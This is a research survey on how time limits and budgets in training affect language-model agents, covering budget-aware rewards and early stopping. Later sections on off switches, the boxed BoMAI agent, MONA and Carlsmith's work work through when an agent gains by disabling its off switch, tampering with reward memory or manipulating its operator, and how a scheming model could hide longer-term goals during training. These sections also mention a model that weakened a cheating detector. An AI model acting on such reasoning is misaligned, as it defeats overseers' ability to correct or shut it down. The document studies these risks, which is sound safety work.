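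No published evidence links early wrap-up in language-model agents to how training treated time-outs. Cognition observed the behavior of a model that was already trained. Igbinedion and colleagues compared models whose training differed in many ways, and their own training experiment used imitation, with no time limit to vary. Anthropic states in its documentation that it trained Sonnet 4.5 to keep working until its context window ran out, but does not state how it scored runs that used up the window before finishing the work.

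## How do agents trained to obey a budget behave when it is large or absent?

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of rewarding language-model agents for staying within a budget. The agents were told their budget, which varied between episodes. This training gives an agent an incentive to work differently when its budget is large. But the largest budgets tested were only slightly larger than those in training, and no agent was tested without a budget.

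### A budget written into every turn

The agents worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent carries out requests by writing short Python programs, and in BabyAI, a text-based grid world. The budget limited either tokens, calls to the apps' functions (API calls), or steps, where one step is one reply from the model. The prompt stated the total, and after each step the environment added the amount left:

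$$b_{t+1} = b_t - \kappa(a_t)$$

Here b is the remaining budget and κ(a) is the amount of budget that action a uses. Under a step budget, every action uses 1. Under a token budget, an action uses as many tokens as the model wrote for it, including its reasoning.

This is an explicit clock like the one Pardo and colleagues gave their agents, but its starting value varies between episodes. For the larger model, the researchers drew the step budget at random from 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29. If an agent exceeded its budget, the message showed that no steps remained and how far over it had gone. Most of these agents therefore also had practice with a clock that had run out.

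Lamb and colleagues trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, with a separate policy for each environment and type of budget. They did not discount rewards, so any pressure to finish early came from the budget.

### What an overspend costs

The table compares six of the reward designs for a budget of 10 steps. R is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the share of the budget it uses, so 12 steps gives c = 1.2. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

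| Design | Reward | Success in 8 steps | Success in 12 steps | Failure in 8 steps | Failure in 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off at the limit | R, with the run stopped at c = 1 | 1 | 0 (stopped first) | 0 | 0 (stopped first) |
| Zero for overspending | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 for overspending | R if c ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Straight-line penalty past the limit | R − ½(c − 1), down to R − ½ | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.10 |
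| Curved penalty past the limit | R + 1 − 2σ(2(c − 1)) | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Charge from the first step | R − c/2, down to R − 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.60 |

Another design, called Dual, adds a fixed penalty to the straight-line penalty. The fixed penalty for a given budget rises, up to 0.5, while agents exceed that budget more than 5% of the time. A success in 12 steps therefore earns between 0.4 and 0.9.

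Cutting a run off at the budget and giving zero reward for exceeding it produce the same rewards in the table, but they give the agent different training experience. With a cut-off, no training run contains a step beyond the budget. With the zero reward, the run continues, and if another attempt at the same task succeeded within the budget, training makes every action in the over-budget run less likely, including those after the limit. Lamb and colleagues point out that an agent trained with a cut-off cannot exceed its budget in training, so its obedience there is no evidence that it would stop by itself.

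The −1 penalty can make it best to give up. Suppose an agent with a token budget has one piece of work left. It will finish within the budget with probability p, and otherwise it will overspend. If it submits its unfinished work now, it fails but earns 0. With the zero reward, carrying on is worth p, so it should always try. With the −1 penalty, carrying on is worth

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

which is positive only if the chance of success is better than even.

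### Results within the budget

Before training, the 9B model completed 37% of AppWorld tasks within a budget of 36 steps and the 4B model completed 19%, although both could read the budget. The researchers also trained agents that saw the same budget messages but were rewarded only for task success. These agents succeeded more often, but they still often exceeded the budget, and they used about the same number of steps whatever the budget was. An agent can apparently learn to ignore a budget if its reward does not depend on it.

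The agents that lost reward for overspending learned to make more API calls per step when they had fewer steps. With a budget of 10 steps, three of the 9B agents made about 1.9 calls per step. With 32 steps, they made 1.5 to 1.6. The agent trained on task success alone made about one call per step at any budget. The prompt advised all of the agents to combine calls, so the penalized agents learned from their rewards when to follow that advice.

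Lamb and colleagues compared the designs by the percentage of tasks completed within the budget, measuring how many percentage points each design fell below the best one at each budget. Dual had the smallest average shortfall, at 2.92 points, and the straight-line penalty had the largest, at 14.01. The average was 3.33 points for the zero reward and 7.56 for the cut-off, which suggests that agents benefit from experience past the limit.

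Agents trained with the −1 penalty generally kept to their budgets most reliably, but their shortfall was 6.00 points. The researchers suggest that the penalty may make agents hesitant near the limit. This fits the calculation above, though the researchers did not measure how often agents gave up on work they could have finished.

Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per design and setting. When the researchers repeated the straight-line penalty with two more random seeds, the three agents differed by about ten points at intermediate budgets. The gap between the zero reward and Dual is therefore too small to mean much. The gap between the zero reward and the cut-off is larger and is an average over eight settings, but that comparison also needs repeating with more seeds.

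### Budgets larger than any in training

In theory, a large enough budget removes the pressure to finish quickly. Every reward in the table depends on the share of the budget used, which shrinks towards zero as the budget grows. Even when the penalty starts at the first step, a success in 20 steps gets a reward of 0.99 if the budget is 1,000. Because there is no discounting, the best policy is then to complete the task, however many steps it takes. An operator could therefore state a very large budget when there is no deadline, much as Rudin and colleagues held their walking robot's clock at a constant.

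A trained network may not behave that way, because a budget of 1,000 steps is far larger than any it was trained on. The largest step budget in training was 29 for the 9B model, and the largest in testing was 36, about a quarter more. Training also stopped every AppWorld run after 40 steps for the 9B model and 50 for the 4B model, a limit that the prompt did not mention. An agent given a budget of 1,000 steps would therefore have no training on what to do at step 60.

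The agents adapted well within the tested range. On a harder set of AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps, the 9B agents' success within the budget kept rising as the budget grew beyond 29 steps. This alone does not show that they used the extra steps deliberately, because an agent that ignores its budget and always takes 33 steps would fail with a budget of 32 but might pass with 36.

The agents' spending is better evidence. As the stated budget grew, the budget-trained agents generally used more steps and tokens, especially on hard tasks. API calls were an exception, because their number depended mostly on task difficulty. Policies that spent more also generally completed more tasks, even when successes that went over budget were counted. The drop from 1.9 calls per step to 1.5 or 1.6 came with a budget of 32 steps, which was more than any agent had in training. The agents had therefore learned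 to hurry less when the budget was larger, at least slightly beyond their training range.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, found a similar result for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They trained the agents with budgets of one to five searches. On one set of questions, accuracy rose from about 40% with five searches to about 42% with eight. Early in training, the agents saw a running count of the searches left. They then saw only the total budget and had to keep count themselves.

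The reward in this method would keep an agent thrifty even with a huge budget. A correct answer earns a bonus equal to

$$\frac{B - u}{B} \times \left(1 - \frac{u - u_{min}}{u_{max} - u_{min}}\right)$$

where B is the budget, u is the number of searches used, and u_min and u_max are the fewest and most used by any correct answer to the same question. (The published formula adds a small constant to the last denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose one correct answer takes two searches and another takes four. With a budget of five, their bonuses are 0.6 and 0. With a budget of 100, they are 0.98 and 0. The second factor compares the answers with each other instead of with the budget, so a larger budget increases the reward for being the most economical. An agent trained with this reward should not be expected to search freely just because it can.

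Other rewards penalise a model for using less than its budget. *CODA* (2026) describes L1, a method that asks a model to think for a stated number of tokens and deducts 0.0003 points for every token over or under that number. If the prompt asks for 10,000 tokens and the model solves the problem in 2,000, it loses 2.4 points. This trains the model to treat the number as a target, so a very large number could make it ramble. *BudgetThinker* (2025) also penalises answers that are too short, but much less heavily than answers that are too long.

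### Taking the budget away

Lamb and colleagues gave every model the budget text in both training and testing, so they did not test an agent without it. They also acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the remaining-budget messages from that of the accompanying advice, such as combining API calls, and deleting the text would remove both.

The closest evidence comes from reasoning models that give a single answer. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained models under a fixed token limit without telling them about it, then raised the limit. When allowed 64K tokens, Qwen3.5-4B trained with a 4K limit averaged about 5K tokens on AIME problems, compared with 27.3K for the original model. Stating a budget in the prompt did not reliably fix this, because models that had not trained with such statements largely ignored them.

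These models never received a budget message, so they can't show what Lamb and colleagues' agents would do without one. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that telling a model its budget during training may weaken the habit, because the limit then becomes a stated condition. Lamb and colleagues' agents did learn to respond to a stated number, but it is hard to guess how they would respond if it were missing. They could work as they did with a generous budget, a typical one or none at all, since no training episode rewarded one of these responses over the others.

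To look for the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues varied how training treated answers that hit the token limit. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on math problems with an 8K-token limit and tested it on AIME problems with limits up to 64K.

| Treatment of unfinished answers in training | Accuracy with 8K tokens | Accuracy with 64K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Scored as failures | 50.4% | 56.5% |
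| Left out of the update (masked) | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Gradual length penalty, as in *DAPO* | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Made to answer at the limit | 7.0% | 77.2% |

Training with the usual reward of zero for unfinished answers made the model far better at the token limit used in training, but far worse when the limit was eight times as large. Masking helped little at 64K tokens, and the difference from the usual treatment is well within the margin of error for 60 problems.

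The method in the last row comes closest to measuring the value of the interrupted reasoning. When an answer hit the limit in training, the researchers ended the reasoning, let the model write up to 120 more tokens, and scored the result. This preserved nearly all of the original model's ability to use a long budget, but it also removed the gain at 8K. Training may not have taught the model to finish by itself, because it always prompted the model for an answer at the limit, while the test did not.

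Stopping too soon does not fully explain the loss at 64K. Zavidnyi and colleagues took the model trained under a 4K limit, deleted its final answer, appended the word "Wait" and made it continue, up to four times. It wrote over 2,500 more tokens on average, but its AIME accuracy with a 64K limit did not improve. Making an agent continue may therefore not be enough to restore its long-run performance.

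*ContextBudget* (2026) reports that search agents did significantly worse without information about how much context they could use. The limit still applied, so this result is about hiding a budget rather than removing it.

### Can an agent tell how much it will need?

To decide whether to hurry, an agent needs to know how much budget it has left and estimate how much the rest of the task will need. A budget message provides only the first. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this estimation separately in *BAGEN*. They recorded five models working on box-pushing puzzles, web-style searches, software repairs and simulated warehouse management. They then showed each model its own unfinished runs, one turn at a time, and asked it either to give a range for the budget it still needed or to declare the task impossible.

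For every model on every task, the wrong ranges were more often too low than too high. Agents with this bias would tend to run out of budget rather than wrap up early. Wrapping up early would require a different error, such as underestimating the tokens available, as Cognition reported Sonnet 4.5 did.

The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping each run the first time the model judged the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

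That rule would be risky without a deadline. Lin and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it exceeded its budget, which was 2,500 tokens for the box-pushing puzzles, so "impossible" might just mean that a puzzle would take 3,000 tokens. An agent that had learned to stop on this basis might give up on a puzzle it now had time to solve.

The researchers also trained a 7B model to make these estimates. After imitating correct examples, it judged whether a box-pushing puzzle was still feasible with about 90% accuracy, up from 25.5%. Its estimated ranges improved less, containing the true cost 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after imitation and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone failed, in some cases because the model learned to call everything impossible.

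Estimators trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their reward when tested on another, so an agent may respond sensibly to a budget on familiar work and still misjudge a new kind of job. Lamb and colleagues' AppWorld agents transferred better, keeping much of their advantage on a separate set of personal-assistant tasks without further training. However, those tasks used the same programming interface, and the agents had to respond to a budget rather than forecast a cost.

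### Lifting the cut-off

In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave leading models budgets of 5 million tokens and 10 hours, far more than Lamb and colleagues' agents had. (Output tokens counted double, and reused input tokens counted as a tenth.) Each agent had to label millions of items, such as product listings. There were too many for the model to read one by one, so it had to build something that used less of the budget, such as a small specialised model. The agents could check their remaining budget at any time, and the prompt included a warning that the harness would stop them when it ran out.

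Ten models attempted three tasks twice each. Of the 60 runs, 39 ended because the agent declared the task complete, and 21 hit the token limit. Eight of those 21 had not delivered the required output. In one of these, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol noted that it should watch its budget, then started a script that made thousands of calls to the model and soon used up the rest of it.

The researchers then repeated the 21 runs that had hit the limit, with the budget still stated in the prompt but no longer enforced by the harness. Scores on detecting AI-written text, where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.713 to 0.929 for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.500 to 0.800 for GPT 5.6 Sol. On judging whether products matched a search, GPT 5.6 Sol gained only 0.074 and still reached half the score it got by reading items individually. Across all 60 runs, the number that scored clearly below that individual-reading standard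 fell from 48 to 47.

Some of the improvement may have come from the second attempt itself, since the agent might have managed its budget better the second time. The researchers chose these runs because they had run out of budget, often with poor results, and did not also rerun them with the limit in force.

The researchers also did not repeat the 39 runs that ended voluntarily, which are the most relevant to early stopping. At least one of them would probably have ended just as early without a budget. In that run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file with millions of entries, saw the first 49 lines and overlooked a notice that the display was incomplete. It answered those 49 and declared the task complete with about 4.95 million tokens left.

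## Does a time limit in training limit what an agent cares about afterwards?

Some proposals for keeping AI systems under control rely on short time horizons. An agent that can gain nothing after step T has little reason to stop its operator from switching it off shortly before T, and no reason to stop its operator from doing so afterwards. This argument depends on the deadline, so it may not hold when the same agent runs without one.

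### What is it worth to disable an off switch?

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step and its operator will switch it off after step 8. The agent can disable the switch, but this takes three steps, and it earns nothing during them. With a deadline at step 10 and no discounting, disabling the switch gains the agent 2 points from steps 9 and 10 but loses it the 3 points it would have earned while disabling the switch. The agent should therefore leave the switch alone and finish with 8 points instead of 7.

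With no deadline and γ = 0.99, the steps after the eighth are worth

$$0.99^8 + 0.99^9 + \dots = \frac{0.99^8}{1 - 0.99} \approx 92.3$$

and the three lost steps cost 1 + 0.99 + 0.98, or about 3 points. The agent should now disable the switch at once.

An agent with a deadline can also still have a reason to prevent an early switch-off. If the deadline were step 10 and the operator planned to switch the agent off after step 5, the agent would gain 5 points and lose 3 by disabling the switch. Without discounting, the agent gains by disabling the switch whenever the time between the switch-off and the deadline is longer than the time it takes to disable the switch.

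Holding the deadline clock constant kept a walking robot going safely, but within two steps it can give an agent with an off switch a reason to disable that switch. Suppose the agent can see how many steps remain before the switch-off, and the operator holds its deadline clock at 10. On the first step, the agent leaves the switch alone. Two steps later, the switch-off is six steps away but the clock still shows ten steps of work left, so disabling the switch appears to gain 4 points.

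An agent without a clock can be short-sighted and still disable its off switch. If it trains in ten-step episodes where time-outs are treated as terminal, and switch-off warnings come at random moments, then time-outs fall roughly evenly across its states and its effective discount factor is about 0.891.

| Situation | Gain from disabling the switch | Cost | Does disabling pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
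| Deadline at step 10 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Deadline at step 20 | 12 | 3 | Yes |
| Clock held at 10, six steps before the switch-off | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| No clock, ten-step episodes, terminal treatment | 3.6 | 2.7 | Yes |
| No deadline, γ = 0.99 | 92.3 | 3.0 | Yes |

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent deliberately given a short horizon. The agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), is a theoretical design that would need far too much computation to build. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent maximises its total reward for the current episode and ignores later episodes. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens,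 and the agent gets 0 for any remaining steps. If nobody presses the button, the episode ends at a time limit.

The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, and only after the operator has left the room. By then the episode's rewards are final, so gaining power outside the room can't increase them. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent unambitious. They present it as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with almost any goal tend to seek power because power helps them achieve it.

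The argument assumes that no information leaks from the room and that nobody tampers with the computer. The agent must also come to believe, from experience, that outside events can't affect its current reward. It might instead conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process that would later alter that memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's past experience fits both beliefs equally well.

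To favor the harmless belief, the researchers make the agent prefer models of the world that use little memory during an episode. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the episode ends. If a model needs ℓ memory cells, its initial weight includes a factor of

$$\beta^{\ell}, \quad 0 < \beta < 1$$

With β = 0.5, ten extra cells reduce this factor about a thousandfold. The researchers prove that the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

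The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model of the harmful kind needs more memory than a true model does. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence in ten simulated control tasks. For each task, they found the smallest neural network among the above-average entries on a public leaderboard. Its widest layer had 8 to 24 units for tasks with two to four state variables, but 400 and 1,600 units for two tasks with 24 variables. Since those two tasks have the same number of variables, difficulty must matter as well as size. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it.

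The theorem guarantees nothing about the agent's early episodes. An unambitious agent may also do harm. It has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct, and it could threaten damage outside the room to get a higher reward. The researchers doubt that such threats would be very dangerous, because the operator could defeat them by doing nothing after leaving the room.

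### What fails if the episode never ends?

Suppose the operator of BoMAI stopped dividing its run into episodes, so that the agent counted all its future rewards. If the operator could leave and come back while rewards still counted, influencing the outside world would become useful to the agent. The preference for small models would also stop helping, because even a true model would have to represent the outside world to predict rewards.

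If the operator's leaving instead ended the rewards for good, the agent would have a strong reason to keep the operator in the room. The original design already contains a mild version of this incentive, since the agent can lose up to 50 points if the operator leaves with 50 steps left. The time limit caps that loss. Without the limit, the door button would work like the off switch in the first example.

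Isolation matters as much as the time limit, because a fast enough plan could earn reward within a single episode. Cohen and colleagues (2021) describe a version of BoMAI that tries to improve the operator's predictions. They warn that, outside the sealed room, this version would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better predictor.

*MONA* (2025) proposes a way to keep a short horizon without giving up foresight. The agent maximises only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval:

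$$r^I + r^A$$

Here r^I is the reward for the current step and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The sum resembles the target in partial-episode bootstrapping, except that the estimate of the future comes from the overseer instead of from the rewards the agent has received.

In the off-switch example, each step spent on the switch loses 1 point immediately. An overseer who wants the switch to work would not approve of tampering with it, so the agent should leave it alone, with or without a deadline. The overseer's foresight then limits the agent's, and the agent can still exploit an overseer who misjudges a single action. *MONA* justifies this trade-off on the grounds that cheating in one step is easier to address than cheating through a multi-step plan.

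### The episode that training rewards

These proposals work only if training produces an agent that doesn't care about anything past the intended horizon. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes two easily confused meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit people choose to call an episode, such as one game of chess. The incentivized episode is the span of time after an action over which training directly punishes a model for ignoring consequences. If training lasts six months, this span can't exceed six months, because no update can respond to anything that happens after training ends. The span may be much shorter than that, and it may also be longer than the intuitive episode.

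Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode, taking always earns 1 point more than giving. But an agent that always gives receives 10 points a day from the second day onward, while one that always takes receives 1. Training that compares results within each day therefore favors taking, while a selection process that compares agents over many days favors giving.

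Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. They set the discount factor γ to 0, so that only the current reward should matter and the agent should always defect. Simple learning algorithms did, but Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, sometimes learned to cooperate. Of five agents whose results Carlsmith reproduces, three learned to defect and two cooperated almost 90% of the time. Carlsmith tentatively suggests that an agent that often cooperates also often benefits from its own earlier cooperation, which makes cooperating look better than it is on any single step.

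Population-based training, which trains several agents at once and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best, could also produce cooperation. An agent that cooperated earlier may score well when the agents are compared, even though the algorithm that trains each agent ignores the future. Krueger and colleagues fixed both problems by rotating the agents between copies of the environment, so that no agent benefited from its own earlier choices. Rotation did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender.

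Even an agent that cares only about the reward for one episode can have a long horizon if that reward can be changed later. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants the number recording its reward never to be edited, which would give it a reason to gain power and keep it indefinitely. Carlsmith therefore warns trainers against changing the rewards for old episodes. The problem resembles the tampering problem in BoMAI.

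### Do goals stop where the rewards stop?

Training may produce a longer-term goal even if it never rewards one. Suppose one policy aims to earn as much as possible by step 10, and another aims to earn as much as possible over all time. If training never includes an off switch, both earn 10 points, so training favors neither. If it includes the switch from the first example, the second policy disables it and earns 7 points while the first earns 8, so training favors the first.

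This correction fails if the second policy recognises that it is in training. It can then leave the switch alone, earn 8 points, and wait for a run in which it can disable the switch without losing anything it cares about. *Scheming AIs* uses "schemer" for a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later.

Carlsmith's main reason to expect longer-term goals is that goals don't normally come with time limits. A model given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may learn to care whether the problem is ever solved, even after the five minutes are up. It may also measure time in tokens, mouse clicks or simulated steps, and a habit of finishing within 100 clicks doesn't determine whether the model cares about what happens next week.

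The main reason to doubt that a model would develop goals that extend beyond the episode is that training penalises them whenever they reduce reward within it. A model given five minutes to solve a problem would score badly if it spent them writing an appeal for someone to solve it within the next century. Trainers can look for such goals by offering the model gold coins now or more of them after the episode, then penalising it if it waits. Carlsmith thinks this could work well on a model that doesn't yet understand how its training works, but one that does might strategically decline the later coins.

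The length of the episode also matters. A model that cares only about reward within a month-long episode could still try to take control of the reward process if that would get it more reward within the month. Carlsmith also suspects that training on longer episodes makes a model somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, because it gets more practice thinking about distant consequences. He calls part of this intuition "very hazy".

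*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, considers models that want reward for its own sake. It argues that the text a model is trained on before reinforcement learning may encourage it to identify with every copy of itself, and so to care about their rewards too. Training penalises this only if episodes affect one another, for example when one copy could do worse on its own part of a shared program to help another copy with its part. According to the post, current training mostly lacks such interactions.

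The post's main author tentatively gives a 55% chance that near-future models of this type will care only about reward in the current episode, a 25% chance that they will care about later rewards and hide this to protect their goals, and a 20% chance that they will care about later rewards without hiding it. The post cites an experiment in which a model weakened a tool for detecting cheating, although nobody would use the tool on it in that episode. Researchers had deliberately built that model to cheat, so its behavior is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such goals.

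### Bootstrapping past the limit

Suppose the first agent trains with partial-episode bootstrapping in ten-step episodes, with γ = 0.99, and learns accurate values, 100 for a state in which it is still running and 0 for one in which it is off. Disabling the switch then gains it

$$\underbrace{0.99^8 + 0.99^9}_{\text{steps 9 and 10, about 1.8}} + \underbrace{0.99^{10} \times 100}_{\text{after the limit, about 90.4}} \approx 92.3$$

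This is the same gain as with no deadline, and 98% of it comes from the estimated value at the time-out. Treating the time-out as terminal and giving the agent a clock would leave a gain of only 1.8 points, less than the roughly 3 points given up to get it. So including the estimated value makes the agent competent at an endless task, but also removes the short horizon that would make it indifferent to a late switch-off.

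Whether this counts as a goal beyond the episode depends on how "episode" is defined. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith limits the incentivized episode to consequences that happen before the training update and influence it. Feedback based on predicted consequences doesn't extend it, even if the prediction is accurate. By that definition, bootstrapping leaves the incentivized episode at ten steps but trains the agent to look further ahead. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith discusses a similar method, in which people reward a model now for actions they expect to increase a company's profit over the next year. He thinks it is likely to raise the risk of scheming.

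One reader of the post argued in a reply that the concept of the incentivized episode is confused. The reader objected that Carlsmith rules out some routes to longer-term goals by definition, when they might only be rare. Bootstrapping is a good test of the concept because it can produce an agent that acts for the sake of step 1,000 even when a time limit ends every update after ten steps.

But trainers can treat a switch-off differently from a time-out. The first calculation assumed that the agent learns a value of 0 for being off. If the training code treats the switch-off as an interruption and bootstraps from the last running state, the agent learns a value of 100 there, as if it would keep running. Disabling the switch then gains nothing and still takes three steps. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* used the same remedy when a human expert stopped the agent.

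An agent trained this way can be far-sighted about its task without treating the switch-off as a loss. But it also has no reason to save its work or put down what it is carrying before the switch-off. The method works only if the algorithm gives the last running state the same value as other running states. An agent that plans with its own model of the world might also work out that it earns no reward while off.

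### Networks that never do the sum

A trained network does not necessarily calculate whether 92 is more than 3. Krueger and colleagues separate three questions that the calculation does not distinguish. An incentive is present if some behavior would increase reward, revealed if the learning algorithm would learn that behavior given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the agent actually behaves that way. Bootstrapping at the time limit can reveal an incentive that treating the limit as terminal hides, but the agent may still not pursue it.

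A simulated robot, for example, would have to discover by trial and error that three unrewarded steps disable the switch. If it tries the necessary action at random on 1% of steps, it will take that action three times in a row about once in a million attempts. A Hopper that never encounters a switch in training has no reason to treat one as anything but an obstacle, although it learned through bootstrapping to value the distant future. For such agents, the calculation predicts what training would reinforce if the agent found it, but does not reliably predict what an untested agent will do.

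Language models don't need to find the switch by accident, because their training text describes off switches. But the calculation is less relevant to them because GRPO has no value function, so it doesn't teach a reasoning model that the future beyond the limit counts or assign a value to being switched off. Any concern the model has for later events must come from elsewhere, such as human writing, its instructions, or the way it generalises from rewarded answers.

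The horizon may not be a separate part of the network that training can set. Carlsmith contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, which is general reasoning applied to a distinct goal, with a "messy" kind made up of many habits and impulses. A messy system could keep the habit of finishing quickly and still try to prevent an interruption. Reasoning models trained under a short limit kept such a habit, but those experiments did not test whether the models cared about anything that happened after they answered.
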